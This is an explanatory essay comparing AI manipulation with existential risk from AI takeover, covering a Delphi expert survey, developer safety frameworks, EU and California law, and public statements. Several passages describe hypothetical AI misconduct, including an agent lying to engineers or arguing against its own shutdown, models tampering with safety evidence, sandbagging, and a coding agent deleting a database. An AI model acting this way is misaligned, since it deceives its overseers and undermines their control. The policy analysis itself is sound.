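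### The case for putting manipulation first

Criminals already use AI to deceive people, as in the $25 million Arup fraud. Richards and his co-authors argue that the first priority should be the suffering that current and near-future technologies could cause, since researchers have documented such harms and proposed solutions. A funder can also find out whether a solution works. For example, a bank could introduce a new fraud warning in half its branches and compare customers' losses there with losses at the other branches.

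Some remedies for manipulation by AI need little new science. Companies already train staff and buy software to resist phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into revealing a password, and they could do the same for AI manipulation. Sohl-Dickstein suggests a protective filter that rewrites messages to remove the manipulative parts but keep the information. App stores could ban apps that have abnormal effects on people's behaviour. Researchers could measure how a model's influence over a person grows with the model's size and the amount of data it has about that person.

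A danger that is easier to measure is not necessarily a bigger one. The best evidence about political manipulation partly counts against making it the first priority, because eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved support for basic income by only about one percentage point. Future systems may be far more persuasive, but that is a forecast, and a case for prioritizing manipulation that relies on it loses much of the advantage of having better evidence.

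The remedies may also be less effective than they look. The models in the British political experiments persuaded people mainly with factual claims, so a filter that removed appeals to guilt and false urgency but kept the claims might leave most of the influence intact.

Richards and his co-authors add that defences against today's scammers are also the most obvious way to prepare for a manipulative superintelligence. They think trying to predict such a system's tactics might be interesting but wouldn't give anyone concrete steps to take. Their argument is more convincing for some tactics than for others. Phishing training teaches people to be suspicious of strangers, so it would do little to protect a politician from an AI that has given him excellent advice for years.

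### How preventing manipulation could reduce existential risk

Work on one danger may also reduce the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 4%, and that a quarter of that risk, or one percentage point, comes from catastrophes that depend on manipulation. A programme that halves how often manipulation succeeds would prevent half of those catastrophes, lowering the total risk by 0.5 percentage points.

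An AI system or a dictator whose manipulation fails might turn to hacking or force instead. If half of the blocked cases reach catastrophe another way, the programme removes only 0.25 points:

4% × ¼ × ½ × (1 − ½) = 0.25 percentage points.

| Assumption | Risk removed | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked cases never reach catastrophe another way | 0.5 points | 3.5% |
| Half of them do | 0.25 points | 3.75% |
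| The independence claim is true | 0 points | 4% |

A funder who believed the independence claim would conclude that the programme had no effect on existential risk. They would be wrong in the example, because a quarter of that risk arises through manipulation.

The mistake could change which programme gets funded. Suppose a second programme costs the same and removes a tenth of the other three points of existential risk, or 0.3 points. The manipulation programme is better if none of the cases it blocks happen by another route and worse if half do, with the two programmes equal at 40%. A funder who assumed independence and cared only about existential risk would always choose the second programme, without asking about other routes. The manipulation programme would also prevent ordinary fraud, which the table leaves out.

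Making an AI half as persuasive can reduce its chance of successful manipulation by more or less than half, depending on how many people it needs to recruit. In the earlier model, an AI recruits people one at a time. If its chance of winning each one over falls from 20% to 10%, while the chance that each raises the alarm stays at 5%, its chance of recruiting five people falls from about 33% to 13%. But if it needs only one ally, its chance falls from 80% to about 67%, because it can keep trying until someone agrees or raises the alarm.

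Nobody has reliable estimates of how much existential risk involves manipulation or how often a blocked attempt would succeed by other means. The example mainly shows what a funder would need to find out.

### The case for a joint portfolio

Sohl-Dickstein recommends judging each AI risk by its probability, its severity, its effect on people's ability to handle later risks, and whether the person choosing what to work on has unusual skills or resources for reducing it. He expects many AI risks to happen at once. If manipulation and job losses disrupted governments and courts in the near future, those institutions would be less able to deal with a more dangerous AI later.

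He thinks a catastrophe from misaligned superintelligence is unlikely but could be severe. He expects AI systems to behave less coherently as they become smarter, instead of single-mindedly pursuing a slightly wrong goal. But he doesn't ask everyone to share his priorities, and thinks things will go better if different groups work on different risks. He focused on technical remedies because of his training, and called for people from other fields to work on the rest.

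Diminishing returns also favour spreading effort across both categories. The first ten researchers on a problem will probably take the most promising projects, leaving less promising ones for the next hundred. Even if existential risk deserves most of the money, at some point another dollar would do more good against manipulation.

Richards and his co-authors consider the suggestion that people should prioritize all these risks, and reply that money and attention are limited. A legislature, for example, can pass only so many laws in a year, and calling every risk a priority doesn't settle which bill to debate first.

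The comparison with investing can also mislead. An investor buys many shares so that one bankruptcy won't ruin her, but a small charity doesn't face that problem, because other organisations fund the work it leaves out. It might do the most good by spending everything on one neglected project. A joint portfolio therefore makes more sense for a government, or for all funders taken together, than for each funder separately.

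Some projects in a portfolio can also work against each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, warns that many forms of misuse call for seemingly contradictory remedies. Closer surveillance might catch a terrorist before he releases a virus, but officials might gradually start using it for other purposes, including keeping a dictator in power.

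### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries compared the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can change their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

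For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Each expert could also choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns, including risks outside their own field.

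If things carried on as usual, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, the highest of any risk. They gave misalignment about 17%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm with precautions | Share of experts choosing it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 11% | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 5 to 10% | 22.1% |
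| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 21.6% |
| Misalignment | 9% | About 18% |

The 18% comes from PPC Land, a trade news site, and is less certain than the other figures because the same article is wrong about which risk was the experts' most common concern. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each would have had a share of 12.5%. The experts were thus more worried about all five than about the average risk, but were far from agreeing on a single priority. The gap between disinformation and dangerous capabilities is only one or two people.

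#### What the categories include

The study didn't separate existential risk from manipulation, so these figures can't show which should come first. "Dangerous capabilities" includes persuasion and manipulation, along with deception, weapons development, cyberattacks and an AI's ability to spread copies of itself. The category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI systems and malfunctions. A fraudster's chatbot and an AI that gained power through persuasion could therefore both contribute to the 21.5%. One expert counted the extra casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which involve neither manipulation nor a takeover.

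"Misalignment" is much broader than takeover. One expert's example was a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while trying to complete its task. Another expected many small failures by AI systems with narrow goals, rather than one superintelligence that would be either safe or disastrous. "Disinformation and influence" includes surveillance and censorship as well as propaganda, while fraud is a separate category.

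#### What "catastrophic" means

The threshold for a catastrophe was more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people worldwide), at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. COVID-19 killed several million people and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, but neither permanently destroyed humanity's potential. The 2022 forecasting tournament used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Saeri and his co-authors give this higher threshold as one reason such tournaments produced much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%.

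The study covered ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech, the research group that helped run it, told experts to use the highest level that applied to any of them. A computer failure that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic. So would human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, because the scale had no higher level for irreversible harms. Replacing the 4% in the earlier example with the 21.5% would therefore be a serious mistake.

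Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers for such a study may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. They also didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. Precautions lowered the estimate for dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points and for misalignment by eight, which might mean that experts expected the precautions to work. But the estimates for these risks also started out higher, so there was more room for them to drop.

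### Remedies that serve both aims

Saeri and his co-authors point out that one AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into the model could reduce several risks at once. Other remedies reduce only one risk.

| Remedy | Effect on everyday manipulation | Effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to be honest | Makes them harder to use for scams | Makes a takeover by deception harder |
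| Detect manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended | Protects users from harmful flattery | Might expose a system that is seeking power |
| Teach people to recognise AI manipulation | Helps against scams by strangers | Helps little against an AI they already trust |
| Have banks phone customers before large transfers | Can stop a fraud in progress | Almost none |
| Make biological design tools refuse to design weapons | None | Makes an engineered pandemic less likely |
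| Keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Almost none | Removes one route to nuclear war |

People who disagree about priorities can often support the first two remedies. Richards and his co-authors, who oppose making extinction by AI a global priority, still want research on detecting manipulative behaviour that emerges without anyone intending it. They argue that its immediate benefits justify the funding, so supporting it doesn't require believing in superintelligence.

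Protection against manipulation can also make other remedies work better. Sohl-Dickstein suggests laws that would require people to take an active part in many decisions, so that society doesn't drift out of human control. But a human who has to approve an AI's plans provides little protection if the AI can talk her into approving anything.

A measure that reduces both dangers is not always the best choice. Honesty training might reduce both slightly, while refusals in biological design tools might prevent a pandemic that would kill millions. Some measures help with one danger at the expense of other goals. Richards and his co-authors accept that limiting the open release of AI models makes sense for someone trying to prevent an autonomous AI from escaping human control, but they warn that it could also make AI systems less transparent and help monopolies. Outside researchers might then find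 it harder to discover that a company's chatbot was manipulating its users.

Honesty training and refusals would do little about the competition that pushes companies to release systems too early, or about the concentration of wealth and power in a few firms. Saeri and his co-authors say these problems call for measures such as competition policy and labour protections.

### How organisations divide their effort

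Research organisations often set priorities that don't fit neatly into a division between existential risk from an AI takeover and manipulation. AlgorithmWatch, for example, focuses on present and near-future problems, which include much more than manipulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its analysis of how people might misuse very advanced AI, considers war the biggest threat, because it could be so severe and because new technologies have often done their greatest damage in wars. It also singles out cyberattacks and biological weapons as near-term dangers.

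The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the Delphi study for a wider audience, calls for stronger controls on large risks, enforceable rules for developers, and international cooperation on risks that cross borders. These three recommendations depend on how large a danger is, who can reduce it, and whether one country can do so alone, not on whether the danger is existential or manipulative.

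Treating existential risk and manipulation as separate specialisms can leave gaps. A charity that protects elections might study how chatbots influence voters, while a laboratory that works on takeover might study whether an AI has dangerous goals. Each could reasonably expect the other to study whether an AI could talk its developers out of switching it off. Funders could prevent this by making one organisation responsible for the question, even if they kept the rest of their budgets separate.

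## How company frameworks and laws divide the two dangers

A company that develops AI has to decide which staff check whether a model could manipulate people and which check whether it could escape control. Several large developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes capable enough to cause them. These frameworks mainly cover frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. The European Union and California now regulate how developers handle the most serious dangers, but only the EU names manipulation as one of them.

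### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" and, separately, new measures for the risk that misaligned models might stop people from directing, modifying or shutting them down. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), published in April 2026, still separates the two, with one section on misuse, covering weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and another on misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research.

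A model reaches Google's manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A chatbot that moves opinions by ten points might fall below the threshold, because Google also has to judge where people would use it and how much harm would follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

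Google also sets lower "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may reach the full threshold before the next complete assessment. When a model crosses one, the company works out how close the model is to the full threshold and prepares a response. If the model reaches the full threshold, the company takes three steps before releasing it:

1. Staff develop safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring of accounts and checks on users' identities.
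2. They test the safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
3. An internal governance body decides whether it agrees.

For misuse, these steps apply only to releases outside the company. The rules on misalignment also cover high-risk uses inside it, because a misaligned model could do harm there without any outside user. The manipulation safeguards would therefore not apply to a very manipulative model that only Google's own researchers used. Checks on internal use would apply only if the model also reached a misalignment threshold. A model reaches one of these, for "stealth and situational awareness", when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control by understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight. Talking an engineer out of a shutdown might count as getting around oversight,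 but the definition does not mention persuasion.

Google also recommends weaker protection against theft for a highly manipulative model than for one that could automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation would do harm more slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. That makes sense for a propaganda campaign, which journalists and rival parties can see and answer, but less so if a thief uses the model to manipulate a few ministers in private.

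Outsiders know little about how close Google's models are to the threshold. A company representative told Axios about a new set of evaluations that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) named manipulation as one of four main areas of risk. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reported that the next version had reached several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached, and complained that Google gave only a quick summary.

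More detail would not remove the need for judgement. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues alongside the new threshold. Those experiments can show that a model persuades more people to choose an imaginary fund, but there is no agreed way to convert such a result into expected harm on a severe scale. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, called the new version an improvement but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

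### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Five months before Google added manipulation, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In the 2023 version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each danger from low to critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would instead deal with persuasion by using the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating covert influence operations.

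Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It also argued that many of the problems with persuasion needed solutions across society, and it supported state laws on identifying the source of AI-generated content. The blogger thezvi called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators instead of a core category of risk.

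The last criterion is easiest to defend as a reason for leaving out ordinary propaganda, which usually works slowly and gives people time to respond, but it is a poor reason for leaving out the worst cases. If a ruler used AI persuasion to gain power and then made that power permanent, the harm would be irremediable even if the persuasion took years. The measurement criterion favours dangers that are easy to test. Researchers can measure how much a chatbot changes people's opinions, but not how likely it is to help create a dictatorship.

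OpenAI fully tracks only one danger related to control, AI self-improvement, so the revision did not simply put loss of control ahead of manipulation. The company placed long periods of independent work, deliberate underperformance, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards in "research categories", which cover dangers that might become severe but do not yet meet all five criteria. It was still using the framework in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra.

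A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does cover manipulation, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. It explains how the company meets its legal obligations in Europe and California. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for each of these risks except manipulation. In the highest tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and people monitoring it cannot reliably tell whether it is evading their control. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation because it considers the field too new and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

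OpenAI has a point about influence operations. A campaign might consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless, and an investigator may notice it only when the same customer posts them from hundreds of accounts. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal that. But monitoring finds a problem only after the public has begun using the model, and it can't protect people from a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. It also depends on employees, whom a misaligned model might try to manipulate too.

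### Manipulation as a sign of misalignment

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no threshold for people who use AI to manipulate others. The voluntary policy is meant for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research.

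Manipulation comes into the policy through misalignment. Anthropic is concerned about AI systems that organisations rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are skilled enough at subterfuge to carry out sabotage that would substantially and irreversibly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. The company thinks systems inside AI companies will have the best opportunity in the near term, because they could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about safety. Some of this interference would be data tampering, but a false safety report that deceived an engineer would also be manipulation.

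Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, that case would probably include evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Anthropic adds that when AI does much of the research, people assessing a model's safety should consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the evidence.

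Google's manipulation threshold and Anthropic's policy therefore cover nearly opposite cases. A government that used a chatbot for propaganda could fall under Google's threshold but not under any of Anthropic's. An agent that lied to the staff testing it would fall under Anthropic's misalignment threshold, whereas Google's manipulation threshold assumes a person is misusing the model.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's announcement of the framework in December 2025 mentioned loss of control but not manipulation. In July 2026, its Transparency Hub described the framework as covering both loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic also left manipulation out of its June 2026 proposal for legislation, which called on governments to require developers to test for four catastrophic risks (Anthropic,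 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed these as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic studies election integrity and other effects on society under other policies.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act treats some manipulation as unacceptable whatever safeguards a company has. Article 5 bans an AI practice only if it meets all of these conditions:

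1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The fitness chatbot that used guilt to keep a customer would probably escape the ban, because an unwanted subscription is a small loss. A chatbot that befriended a retired teacher and talked her out of her savings would be much more likely to meet all four conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and partly very subjective. The vagueness was a concern before the law was final, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed more precise definitions of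 several terms in the European Parliament's draft.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional and whether it has to be hidden, but lawmakers settled both questions for legal purposes. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that its chatbot learned the technique during training. The ban can also apply when the influence isn't hidden. Explanatory text in the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the risks of powerful technologies, covers people who are aware of a technique but still can't control or resist it.

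The ban has little to do with loss of control. It could apply to a misaligned system that deceived people and caused significant harm, but it would not require a developer to find out in advance whether a model was able or inclined to do this.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with those earlier checks. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that developers may choose another way to comply and that signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

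Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four dangers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If signatories find a danger unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. Manipulation and loss of control therefore have the same formal status, unlike in the Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's voluntary policy.

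The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception as a possible cause. Its definition of manipulation covers strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Including decision-makers matters because a person or an AI system seeking power might need to influence only a few people. OpenAI took much of its governance framework's wording from the Code, but the framework's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion or democratic processes. They do not include privately manipulating a minister or a chief executive.

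The Code also separates dangers from their sources. One list covers what a model can do, including manipulating, persuading and deceiving people, and another covers what it tends to do, including using those abilities harmfully. Sources on either list could contribute to any of the four dangers, so a test of whether a model can trick people out of their passwords should count towards several assessments. This works better than assigning each ability to a single danger, but only if the people who assess different dangers share their results.

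### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has a narrower purpose. Anthropic, which supported it, explains that since January 2026 the law has required developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. The model must also do at least one of the following:

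- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation is not on the list, but some of it counts as theft, which includes theft by false pretences (obtaining property by lying). An AI agent that acted alone and tricked investors out of $2 billion could therefore cause a catastrophe as the law defines it. If a fraudster closely supervised the agent, the same theft would not count under that provision. Reaching the financial threshold would also take more than 40 frauds the size of the one against Arup, and they would have to form a single incident.

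A secret campaign to swing an election would not count, even if the winner went on to abolish elections permanently, because it would not involve any of the listed acts. The law covers loss of control more directly, but only when the damage is large enough. An agent that talked an engineer out of shutting it down might have evaded her control, but the incident would not be catastrophic unless it could also contribute to deaths, injuries or losses on the required scale.

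### Where three difficult cases would go

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which sets no rules for companies, separates malicious use from malfunctions much as Google separates misuse from misalignment. Its third category, systemic risks, includes risks to human autonomy and helps classify harms that nobody intends.

The table compares how the schemes would handle three cases. In one, an AI agent lies to an engineer at the company that developed it to avoid being switched off. In another, a political party secretly uses chatbots to swing an election. In the third, a chatbot that learned to flatter people for their approval gradually misleads millions of users.

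| Scheme | Agent lies to engineer | Party swings election | Chatbot flatters millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Misalignment, if the agent is capable enough of evading oversight | Manipulation threshold | No clear place, since nobody is misusing the model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Research category | Handled elsewhere | Handled elsewhere |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control, with tiers | Manipulation, without tiers | No clear place |
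| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Misalignment threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| EU ban | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Possibly, since intention is not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control, and perhaps manipulation | Manipulation | Perhaps, as a harmful tendency |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the potential damage is very large | Not covered | Not covered |
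| International AI Safety Report | Loss of control | Influence and manipulation | Probably human autonomy |

Flattery is the danger these frameworks and laws are most likely to miss, because most of them address either malicious people or systems that escape control, and a flattering chatbot involves neither. Companies can still correct flattery through ordinary product testing, and it would usually be far less serious than the dangers the frameworks are meant for. The omission would be more serious if people came to depend on one assistant for most of what they know.

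Almost every framework or law has a category that covers an AI agent that lies, but a company could classify this danger correctly and still fail to test for it if its manipulation and loss-of-control teams each left the testing to the other. The teams could instead run a simulation in which the model argues against its own shutdown with employees who have the authority to order a shutdown, and use the result in both assessments.

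## How the division shapes public communication

A company can give each danger its own chapter in a safety framework, but a public warning often has to fit into a sentence or a headline. Its writers must decide whether to name extinction, manipulation or both. Their choice affects who will sign the warning and what readers think the problem is.

### Statements that name extinction alone

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Its one sentence calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

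The organisers deliberately kept their statement on extinction risk narrow. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which mentioned a "broad spectrum" of AI risks but said people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe ones. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the LessWrong forum, expressed hope of moving existential risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.

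People who disagree about the cause of an outcome can sign the same statement if it names only the outcome. One signatory might fear a misaligned superintelligence, and another a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. The comparison with nuclear war also helps readers who know nothing about AI understand how serious the harm would be.

But the sentence leaves out how extinction might happen, how likely it is and what anyone should do about it. It also leaves out catastrophes that people would survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, did name misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. Many readers probably never saw the press release, though, because journalists could quote the whole statement in one line.

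### Statements that name both dangers

Hinton also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent people. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. The call lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and "large-scale manipulation of individuals including children" as risks. It then warns that people may find it increasingly difficult to keep meaningful control of AI, though its main text does not use the word "extinction".

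Naming several dangers helped the campaigners attract a broad coalition. Both PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and the Safe AI for Children Alliance signed the call. But readers can't tell from the list of dangers which harms would be reversible and which would be permanent, or whether manipulation is related to losing control of AI.

The campaign's answers to common questions separate how people use AI from how AI systems behave. One possible red line on use would ban manipulating large populations with AI systems that are more persuasive than human experts. Hackenburg's experiments suggest that AI is already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. But an AI system that privately manipulated its own developers would not cross this line, because it would not be targeting a large population and nobody would be using it to manipulate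 people.

Public statements can also name the causes of risk. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, warns of catastrophic or existential risks from "misuse and loss of control". This wording covers both a dictator using AI and a takeover by AI, without suggesting that human misuse must do less harm. Readers still have to infer that manipulation could play a part in either.

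### The claim that existential risk is a distraction

Some critics object to any talk of existential risk, however carefully worded, because they think it distracts from harm that is already happening. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Britain's House of Lords called fears of an AI apocalypse exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

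*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from articles and interviews. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the group is not entirely neutral. The first premise in their reconstruction is that talk of existential risk has four effects.

| Claimed effect | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
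|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Executives already had money and influence, and academics and charities take part too |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies also react to present problems, as Google did when it suspended an image generator that made historically inaccurate pictures |
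| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and money are not always zero-sum, since new investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. They accept that some trade-offs are possible but conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

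Their reply about legislation looks weaker now that California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, regulates catastrophic risks from AI without naming manipulation. But legislators passed it in addition to the laws on deepfakes. To show that the law was a distraction, a critic would need to find a bill on present harms that failed because legislators were busy with catastrophic ones.

Critics could also argue more simply, without relying on the four effects, that attention is limited and existential risk takes up some that would otherwise have gone to present harms. Richards and colleagues add that people take cues from each other about what to notice, so public discussion tends to gather around a single subject. But it is doubtful that present harms would otherwise have received that attention. An editor who prints a story about extinction might drop one about tax or football rather than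 one about AI fraud. Some readers of the extinction story might also become curious about AI and read about fraud the next day.

### Effects on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

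One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI. Other groups read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers started from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

For each kind of outcome, participants then answered a "capability" question about how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Because that wording mixes two ideas, the researchers later added separate questions about how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

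The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Judgement about immediate risks | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
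|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the fact that, with so many tests, a few results will look significant by luck. After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, the one sign of distraction, narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

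This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of alarming news. The main questions also let people raise their concern about one danger without lowering it for another, while a government with a fixed budget can't do the same with its spending. Because "immediate risks" included bias, misinformation and job losses, the results can't show whether concern about manipulation in particular changed.

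Participants thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. People who warn of extinction therefore can't assume that their listeners will regard it as far worse than widespread unemployment. The ten-point scale may have hidden some of the difference, however, since anyone who gave job losses a nine could rate extinction only one point higher.

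The answers about existential and immediate risks also formed separate clusters, so participants seem to have thought of the risks as different subjects. That may help explain why the two-category framing comes naturally to people. It doesn't support the claim that the dangers are distinct, because people can think about two dangers separately even when one event could involve both.

### What polls ask

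Polls often show widespread concern about AI without showing which danger people consider worse. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a September 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research with about 2,300 responses. Of the respondents, 64% said that advanced AI was at least somewhat likely to endanger humanity's survival at some point, and 80% thought that AI would eliminate a large number of jobs in the next five to ten years. Franzen notes that the firm is aligned with the Democratic Party and that a technology think tank had criticised its AI polling for leading questions.

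The two percentages don't show which danger people worry about more, since someone could expect job losses with near certainty and still worry more about extinction. The survival question also has no deadline, and a danger can threaten humanity's survival without causing extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's press release cited a different poll, in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The similar figure doesn't show that opinion stayed the same, because a threat to humanity's "future" could include a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

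To compare how people see these dangers, a pollster could ask the same respondents how likely extinction, permanent loss of control and widespread manipulation are by the same date, and then ask which one the government should spend the most on preventing. The spending question matters because people may prioritize a less likely danger if they think it would do more harm or be easier to prevent.

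### Effects on news, funding and law

In discussing Hoes and Gilardi's findings, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that public concern could stay the same while editors, funders and legislators change what they work on. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

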